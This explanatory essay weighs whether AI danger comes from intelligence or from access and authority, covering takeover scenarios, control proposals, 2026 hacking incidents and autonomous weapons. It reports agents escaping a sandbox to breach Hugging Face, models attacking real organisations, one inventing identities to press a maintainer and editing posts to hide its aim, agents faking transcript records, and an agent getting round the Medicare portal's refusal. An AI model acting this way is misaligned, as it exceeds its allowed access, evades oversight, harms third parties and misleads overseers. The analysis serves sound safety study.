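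The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason why it should be at the human level. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", and again when the website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone who had set the limit at the accuracy of the best pundits of 1980 would have been wrong. The group concedes that forecasting is a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to choose, since there may not be much room left for improvement.

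Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise tests in which people give up little or nothing if they are persuaded, such as one that asked participants to give a £20 bonus to charity. An AI that wins debates or collects donations therefore wouldn't disprove their prediction. But an AI that hires unwitting helpers, such as a courier or a machinist, doesn't need to persuade anyone to act against their interests.

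### Why knowing how a bomb works doesn't produce one

In 1964, as an experiment, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no experience of bombs to design a nuclear bomb from published information. Within three years they had a credible design, but they had no uranium or plutonium to build it with.

Uranium and plutonium can both serve as fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. A uranium bomb uses uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium but about 90 per cent of weapons-grade uranium. The isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges.

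The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. The natural uranium that contains this much is:

25 kg ÷ 0.0071 ≈ 3,500 kg

A plant that recovered every atom of uranium-235 would therefore have to process about three and a half tonnes of uranium. Real plants leave some of the uranium-235 behind, so they need more uranium. Somebody has to obtain the uranium, turn it into gas, build and repair the centrifuges and supply them with electricity, while inspectors and foreign governments look for signs of the work.

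An AI could help with parts of this, for instance by improving a design or forging an order for equipment, but it couldn't produce the uranium by computation alone. It would also need what *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale. Destroying things generally takes less of this capacity. Stuxnet sabotaged an enrichment plant using only code, but enriching uranium requires a physical plant.

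This limit is weaker for other weapons. A pathogen multiplies, so an attacker needs only a little to start with, and a computer virus needs no special material. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence against biological weapons where people buy materials and suppliers screen orders.

An AI with authority over a nuclear arsenal also wouldn't need to enrich uranium, because governments have already built thousands of warheads. In the forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexei Turchin thinks it unlikely that a military would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces avoid risk and would fear a hack. But he expects that an AI that secretly ruled a country through a human puppet would get that country's nuclear weapons too.

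### Who would keep the servers running?

An AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who run power stations, deliver fuel and replace broken servers. If a tenth of the working servers failed each year (an invented rate), half would still work after about six and a half years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, since many power stations need regular fuel deliveries and all need repairs.

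Turchin concludes that an AI that wants to rule a world without humans needs robots and factories that can run without people. Many writers have imagined that it would use nanotechnology to build microscopic, self-copying robots quickly and in secret. Turchin asks what would happen if such robots were impossible and no AI ever became vastly superhuman. In his scenario, an AI takes power in one country with human help and has robots build more robots there. It then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

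The weak point is the robot economy, which Turchin thinks would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy and include hidden data centres that could survive retaliation. If other countries noticed it, they could attack before it was ready. He suggests building it might take around a year, with chip factories the main difficulty, but gives no calculation. That estimate looks very optimistic beside Forethought's finding that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

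An AI could avoid the problem by waiting until companies had built the robots and automated the power stations, much like the AI in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*. But waiting would give people longer to discover its intentions, and rival AI systems might catch up with it or, as Turchin suggests, take over other countries in the meantime.

An AI without robots could also keep people alive to do its maintenance. Turchin grants that an AI could rule by enslaving humans and would then need no robots. It might not need force either, because engineers already keep power stations running for wages, and few of them know where all the electricity goes. In both cases, the need for maintenance would affect how the AI treated people more than whether it could take control.

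As long as robots are scarce, the need for human maintenance deters an AI that plans ahead and wants to survive. It offers no protection against a mistake by a machine that people have connected to a weapon, such as a faulty program that reports an incoming missile attack, because the program does not plan ahead. A user who wants to kill as many people as possible may also not care what happens to the AI afterwards. Turchin notes that an AI could kill everybody and itself without any robots.

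### Apollo Research's proposal

If access and authority matter so much, the obvious course is to hand them out sparingly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, describe how to do this. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and argue that researchers don't yet understand well enough how an AI's capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. Policymakers can act sooner on three things outside the system:

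- **Deployment context:** what people use the system for, and the setting in which they use it.
- **Affordances:** the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, which correspond closely to access.
- **Permissions:** what the system may do with its affordances, which corresponds closely to authority.

The table applies their advice to an invented example, an AI agent that pays a company's invoices.

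| What to limit | What Stix and colleagues advise | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Decide whether the setting is high-stakes, and look for failures that could spread to other systems | A bakery needs fewer precautions than a company that supplies the army |
| Affordances | Ask whether the task needs each tool, and consider everything the tool makes possible | The agent needs a way to make payments, but not a full email account, which it could also use to reset passwords |
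| Permissions | Grant only the minimum, and weigh the benefits of less oversight against the risks | The agent may pay known suppliers up to £500, and a person approves anything else |

The advice on affordances is the least obvious. An office manager thinks of an email account as a way to send messages, but an agent can also use it to open other accounts, hire people and impersonate its owner. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools and permissions. The limits therefore depend on whether the people who can change them know enough to resist manipulation.

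They also distinguish three degrees of failure. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. The same limits help against both misaligned systems and malfunctions, which might still occur even if researchers solved alignment.

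Stix and colleagues don't expect the limits to hold by themselves. They think economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use AI in riskier settings with wider permissions, until society probably reaches a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough access, authority and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The best people could then do is prevent a trigger through constant monitoring, tests and emergency plans. Stix and colleagues give no probability for any of this.

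The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the risk depends heavily on where and how people deploy a system, and warns that competition may discourage them from limiting its permissions when doing so takes money or time. A company that carefully restricts its agents gives up that money or time itself, though most of the benefit goes to others.

### What if people hand over authority willingly?

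An AI may never need to escape, steal or fight if people keep giving it more decisions to make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is about this kind of slow loss of human control, and compares it to a scenario by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In their scenario, competition pushes institutions to automate their work because automated ones act faster. Automated companies then prefer to trade with one another because their deals close sooner. The scenario ends with the automated industries supporting an economy that doesn't need people, and humanity dying out.

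Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI choose its suppliers, and a human buyer approves each order. A rival stops requiring approval and restocks in minutes instead of days, so the chain does the same. The suppliers can't answer offers that fast, so they automate their sales. After ten years nobody in the trade negotiates by hand, and few people remember how. No manager chose to give up human control of the food supply, but a manager who tried to restore it alone would lose customers.

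Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to stop before they cede too much control, because a poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. This gives firms a good reason to restrict an unreliable AI but little reason to restrict a reliable one, since each success strengthens the case for giving it more authority. A reliable AI would also pass the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to exclude a dangerous robot. They agree that AI could damage society slowly by increasing inequality or weakening democracy, but think such damage is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

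Narayanan and Kapoor's own picture of the future already includes a large transfer of authority. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan imagines AI taking over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what human brains would be for after that. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people would have jobs specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. That would preserve human control if the checkers could refuse and their employers could afford to act on their refusals.

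Gradual disempowerment supports the access-first view because people give the AI its power. The AI doesn't have to outwit a guard or build a secret army, and people could prevent this by keeping their authority.

It supports the other view because the better AI becomes at running a business, the more a company loses by keeping a person in charge. Limits on single systems may not help much either, since each new permission can be sensible on its own. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists two ways superhuman AI with bad aims could take control, a rapid attack and a gradual accumulation of power and resources. In the gradual case, the upkeep problem would shrink by itself, because people would automate the power stations and repair shops to save money.

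All this depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while power stations still needed human operators, those operators could go on strike, which would be a strong means of getting authority back.

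## What have AI systems done with only a network connection?

Before 2026, people on both sides argued mostly from thought experiments and comparisons. In 2026, AI agents with no bodies or weapons broke into the computers of several real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Most of the agents were taking a hacking test, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof.

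### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", a virtual computer that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents could install software packages from an internal service, which could reach the internet to fetch them.

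OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used this service first to leave messages for one another and then to get online. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data, by combining leaked passwords with previously unknown software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took passwords for several internal systems. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Other agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

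The intrusion was deep but did little harm. According to a summary by the email company Paubox, Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several passwords, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. Hugging Face caught the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Dubach writes on his website that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

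Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

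Karnofsky's argument depends on many copies of an AI working together, and these agents did so without being told to. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Sharing makes a large group much more effective, because only one agent has to find each step. If each agent independently had a 1 per cent chance of finding the next step (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 700 would find it is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent.

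The real advantage was probably smaller, since copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. The agents also interfered with each other. One posted that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate, so the incident doesn't show that copies of an AI without that training would work together.

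### Why did the agents attack?

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, because of mistakes in the test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some found the research paper describing the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained.

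Nothing in either account suggests that the agents set out to hurt anyone. But some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. People who fear superintelligence expect something like this, because access is useful for almost any goal, even something harmless like passing a test.

The attack went ahead even though several agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then referred to the goal of finding a solution. Another paused, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

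METR also found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked, where an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. This is a modest version of the faked records Karnofsky imagined. METR's figures are approximate because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

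### Tests with the internet left open

OpenAI had restricted the agents' access, but the agents bypassed the restriction. Two other organisations had left access open, one by mistake and one on purpose.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

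The methods were simple, such as guessing weak passwords, and three different models were involved:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was supposed to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package in a public library, expecting an invented company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, before the library's own security software removed it. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords Claude then used to get further into its systems.
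- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs but carried on, twice explaining that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that the scene was staged, taking the date on the computers, 2026, as proof. The research model concluded that it had broken into a real system and stopped on its own.

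Anthropic sees some hope in its newest model having behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the cause closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude was doing its assigned task under a false belief. That explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but it is a fair description of Mythos 5. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept behaving the same way after its belief had changed.

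The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because it wanted them to have what a skilled human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test.

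In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to get real people to run files it sent them, and left notes that later agents found and used.

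AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and shut down every run within an hour. But AISI admits that in several cases only an alert person prevented a worse outcome, and that no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

Mythos 5 accounts for 9 of the 10 runs. It took part in 43 altogether, so it went beyond the test in about 21 per cent of them. Anthropic's search found a break-in in one of every 23,500 runs. AISI counted failed attempts as well as break-ins, and some of its agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. Even so, a large part of the gap probably exists because Anthropic doesn't connect most of its test environments to the internet.

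### Agents that nobody had asked to hack

One could reasonably respond that a hacking test leads an AI to expect hacking. The programmer Simon Willison similarly writes on his blog that he finds it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and removed the filters.

An incident in Australia is harder to explain this way. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent with ordinary internet access was looking for statistics on public spending on medicines. One site it visited was a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the block. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

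Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says the agent saw only combined health statistics and the names of internal files. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports Albanese saying that nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". His deputy called the impact relatively minor. The government has started a forensic investigation, so this account may change.

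OpenAI's agents had shown the same tendency a month earlier. On 8 May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files because it had no internet access. It tried to break out through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file about proteins left the first note on what became the message board. In all three cases, an agent had an ordinary request, met an obstacle and treated the obstacle as part of the problem to solve.

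OpenAI's agents also wrote about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI had not told the public about it and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. There may be other cases that nobody has found or disclosed, so the known incidents can't reliably show how often this happens.

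### How quickly did anyone notice?

The usual answer to a dangerous program is to switch it off, which requires somebody to know that it is doing something dangerous.

| Target | Earliest known activity against it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August |
| Three organisations attacked by Claude | April | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, from 19 July |
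| People and projects contacted in AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July |

Nobody knew about the Opus 4.7 runs at the time, so nobody stopped them. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal breach on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

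OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service until it failed. Investigators then found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents were back on the internet by a new route.

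Despite these failures, switching an AI off can still work, as it did for AISI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents in June but didn't see why they should. That is a more ordinary problem than an AI that resists being switched off, and it is easier to fix. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

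### Could the agents get money or human help?

Breaking into computers was the agents' strongest skill. They did much worse at the other things an AI without a body would need.

Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package. The account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get the small sum it needed for a number, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require one. An agent that can't raise money will often have no free alternative when it needs a machine part or a month of someone's labour.

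The agents also failed to recruit people. AISI's agent used several false identities but still didn't win over the maintainer. Neither AISI nor the two companies describe an agent hiring a person for a physical task, although such hiring is central to the argument that an AI can act in the physical world through people.

AI has appeared more persuasive in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. But a donor gives to a cause that may well be good, whereas the maintainer had to approve code that could harm other people and knew enough to recognise such code.

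Even willing helpers may not be able to do the work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks in biology. Four of the 77 people who had help from AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6 per cent).

The result is weak evidence that advice from an AI doesn't turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. A difference of one person could easily be chance, and with only nine successes the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues also used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than those that broke into Hugging Face. An AI also wouldn't need to teach a novice if it could hire a trained biologist.

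### How well do tests predict real attacks?

AISI measures hacking in a more controlled way, with a simulated attack on a network that takes 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports results for an earlier version of Mythos. The model did better when AISI let it use more computing power per attempt, and it was still improving at 100 million tokens. Someone with more money could therefore get better results from the same model.

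The simulated networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. The July incidents provide part of the answer. Hugging Face had people who could detect an intruder, and they ended the attack, but only after the agents had reached much of what they were looking for. As far as Anthropic could establish, the organisations that Claude attacked noticed nothing, although Claude's methods were basic.

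None of these targets was a power station, a hospital ward or a weapon. Operators often keep the controls of dangerous equipment off the internet, so a stolen password may be useless without a connection to the machine. Breaking into nuclear systems raises further difficulties.

### Intelligence or access?

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far for the view that intelligence is the main danger. OpenAI had tried to block its agents' internet access, but they got it anyway, and got it again after OpenAI closed the first route. Stix and colleagues advise developers to consider everything that a tool makes possible. This is sensible advice, but to follow it, OpenAI's engineers would have had to foresee that a service for installing software could also carry messages and attacks. As models improve, they will probably find more of these uses before their developers do.

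People who think access matters most can point out that every agent started with a useful tool, and most had much more. Anthropic's and AISI's agents had the whole internet, and the hacking tests ran without the safeguards that companies put on their products. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI has also described a faulty set-up at an outside tester that let its models onto the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations announced such incidents on the same day in August. If the same few mistakes keep causing these incidents, fixing them should prevent many of them.

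The two explanations are compatible, and each fits some incidents better than others. Better access management would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents got past a barrier meant to stop them. The Medicare agent didn't need unusual access, because it used a website it was allowed to visit and got around a refusal.

Nobody has reported a death or an injury from any of these incidents, but none of the agents was trying to cause one. They were looking for flags, files and statistics, and went only where they expected to find them. Someone who wanted to hurt people could point a similar agent at a different target, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach comparable ability soon. The attacker would still have to find a machine that can hurt people and a way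 to control it, and no agent has yet shown that it can do both.

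## How much danger does a gun, a drone or a robot add?

The agents that broke into companies in 2026 had no access to a machine that could hurt anyone. An autonomous weapon is such a machine, and it needs very little intelligence to kill. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn points out in Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* that a landmine is a simple autonomous weapon, because it explodes when somebody steps on it. A weapon with software that recognises people or vehicles can search for them, whereas a mine stays where soldiers bury it.

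### What does a weapon change?

An AI with a weapon can kill someone within seconds of deciding to. A death is permanent, whereas the victims of the 2026 break-ins could change their passwords afterwards. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to study the safety of robots, drones and similar machines, think the most dangerous property of these machines is that they act directly on the world, often irreversibly.

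An armed system also doesn't need to persuade anyone. A gun turret that chooses its own targets needs no further help once a soldier has switched it on. AISI's agent, by contrast, needed a software maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused.

Finally, an armed system can kill just by making a mistake, and robots make some mistakes that chatbots don't. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which words on posters and bags misled real robots. They also report that safety training based on text transfers poorly to images, and that models that can identify a danger in the abstract sometimes fail to avoid it in a real situation. A model that refuses to discuss weapons could therefore still be unsafe when controlling one.

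### What limits the harm?

A rifle runs out of ammunition and a drone runs out of battery. Both can hit only what is within range, and somebody then has to reload or recharge them. People nearby can hide, shoot back or cut the power. A rough estimate of the harm is:

expected deaths = weapons × shots per weapon × chance that a shot kills

The number of shots is either the ammunition each weapon carries or the number it can fire before someone stops it, whichever is smaller.

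Suppose that an armed robot carries 100 rounds and fires 10 a minute. A fleet of 10,000 drones carries one explosive charge each, and the drones strike at a steady rate over 20 minutes. Each shot or charge has a 20 per cent chance of killing one person. (All these figures are illustrative.) If someone stops the attack after five minutes, the robot has fired 50 shots and a quarter of the drones have struck:

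robot: 1 × 50 × 0.2 = 10 deaths

fleet: 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 500 deaths

| Time until someone stops the attack | Deaths from one robot | Deaths from 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 500 |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 2,000 |

The robot runs out of ammunition after 10 minutes and the fleet after 20. Stopping either within a minute prevents at least 90 per cent of the deaths, but stopping it after its ammunition is gone saves nobody.

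The number of machines affects the death toll more than their accuracy does. A single robot that never missed would kill 100 people, while a fleet half as accurate as the one in the table would still kill 1,000. In a real attack, the hit rate would fall as people took cover, but a charge that landed in a crowd could kill several people.

### Why does central command matter?

The fleet kills 2,000 people only if all the drones attack. How likely that is depends on how their owner controls them.

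Suppose that any control program has a one in 10,000 chance each day of starting an attack by mistake. If each of the 10,000 drones has its own program and the programs fail independently, about one drone attacks each day, causing an average of 0.2 deaths a day. If one program controls the whole fleet, the fleet attacks about once every 27 years and kills 2,000 people, which also averages 0.2 deaths a day.

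The averages are equal, but the separate programs are much safer in practice, unless they are copies that share a fault. After the first accident or two, the owner would ground the other drones and look for the fault. With central command, the owner would get no such warning, because the first accident would be the massacre. Central command also makes an attack easier, including for an AI with only a network connection, because the attacker would have to break into one system instead of 10,000.

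But central command also lets people stop the whole fleet from one place. Alt and colleagues note that without it, shutting down a fleet of robots could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Keeping every robot permanently connected would avoid this, but would also give intruders a way in. In a war, the enemy may jam radio signals, and a drone built to keep fighting without a signal can't then receive an order to stop.

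### What have armed machines done so far?

The best-known case is from Libya's civil war, where forces of the UN-recognised government began an offensive in March 2020 against troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

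The panel's wording doesn't establish that a machine killed people on its own, although many news outlets suggested this might have happened for the first time. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone made any particular attack. "Programmed to attack" describes what the weapon could do, and an operator may still have chosen the targets. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* notes that the report also doesn't say whether anyone died in the incident.

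The manufacturer, STM, has not cleared this up. According to The Independent, STM said that the Kargu uses machine learning to select and engage targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that STM denied the drone could strike autonomously after the UN report came out. A company has a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and a good reason to deny it once the UN is investigating. Wreckage can't settle the question either, because it looks the same whether or not a person chose the drone's target.

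A weapon's effectiveness also depends heavily on the forces used alongside it and on the enemy's training. The same offensive used Turkish frigates, air defences, radio jamming and artillery, and Haftar's soldiers had no training against the new weapons. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya credited this combination with turning the war.

In Ukraine, both sides have used drones in enormous numbers, mostly with human pilots. Jamming often breaks the radio link shortly before a drone reaches its target, so some drones carry software that keeps them on a target the pilot has already chosen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the weapons used in Ukraine "partially autonomous" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that, under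 US military definitions, a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous and has a human in the loop. But with this software, a drone can continue its attack after the link is lost, when the pilot can no longer call it off.

A hobbyist can also connect a language model to a gun. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had used ChatGPT to run a motorised rifle turret that aimed and fired when he spoke to it. The developer gave the orders, so the turret was not an autonomous weapon. OpenAI could cut him off because the model runs on its servers, but no company could have done so if he had used a model running on his own computer.

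As of April 2026, the US military was not publicly known to use any of the most advanced AI models inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. There is therefore little evidence of how such a model would behave with a weapon.

### Why would anyone want autonomous weapons?

The simplest reason to let software control a weapon is speed. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, so for decades navies have used guns that can fire at missiles automatically. Supporters also hope for greater precision, because software doesn't get tired, panic or take revenge. A robot that enters a building first may save a soldier's life. Even Amodei, who refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, writes that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence.

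Critics answer each of these points. If a weapon fires within seconds, nobody has time to notice that its target is an airliner and not a missile. A drone that hits exactly the vehicle it selected may still have selected an ambulance. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to start a war, and the other side's civilians would still die in it. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* objects that armies are already using weapons that can target people without meaningful human control, while diplomats have struggled to agree on a response.

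American policy allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a person need not approve each shot. A commander can study the surroundings, decide that the weapon is suitable and activate it, and the weapon may then choose its own targets.

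That judgement holds only while the surroundings stay the same. They may not change for hours on the open sea, but in a town a school bus can turn the corner a minute after the commander activates the weapon. The case for autonomy is therefore much stronger for a ship defending itself against missiles than for drones hunting people in streets.

### Who could refuse an order?

An army of machines could also be dangerous to the country that owns it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power. A coup today needs many soldiers to obey, and they can refuse, warn the government or stay in barracks. Machines that obey whoever commands them would remove this obstacle. Alt and colleagues make the same argument about robots, and expect that a coup would need the agreement of only a few leaders instead of thousands of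 people.

Secrecy would also be much easier. If each of 1,000 soldiers had an independent 1 per cent chance of warning the government (an invented figure), a warning would be almost certain. With five conspirators, the chance of a warning would be about 5 per cent.

The machines wouldn't need to be especially intelligent, because the plotters could do the planning and the machines would only have to patrol streets, guard buildings and follow orders. This makes a coup a good example of danger that comes from authority. A few thousand armed machines in the capital, rather than a fully automated army, might be enough if the remaining soldiers hesitated.

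Replacing human soldiers with machines might not make coups much easier. Soldiers are an imperfect safeguard, since many have taken part in coups willingly. Machines would still need people to maintain them, and those people could refuse to work. Developers could also train military AI to reject unlawful orders. That would help against an obvious coup, but less so after a disputed election, when two people might both claim to be the lawful commander.

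A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* raises another problem with using an AI to seize a country. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If it turned out to be misaligned, it could keep the power for itself instead of handing it to them.

### What did Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about?

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in January 2026 to allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

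Amodei objected to the weapons mainly on technical grounds. He wrote that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for them, would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians, and can't be counted on to show the judgement of trained troops. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

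The government objected to Anthropic setting the limits. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, argued that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

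Both sides could be right, because a model can be too unreliable to control a weapon even if an elected government can judge that better than the company that supplies the model. A supplier's refusal is a fairly weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can turn to another company. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write the requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law or withhold money for autonomous weapons. Either measure would bind the military regardless of which company it used.

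On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to declare the company a "supply-chain risk". This label lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Hegseth applied it under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court.

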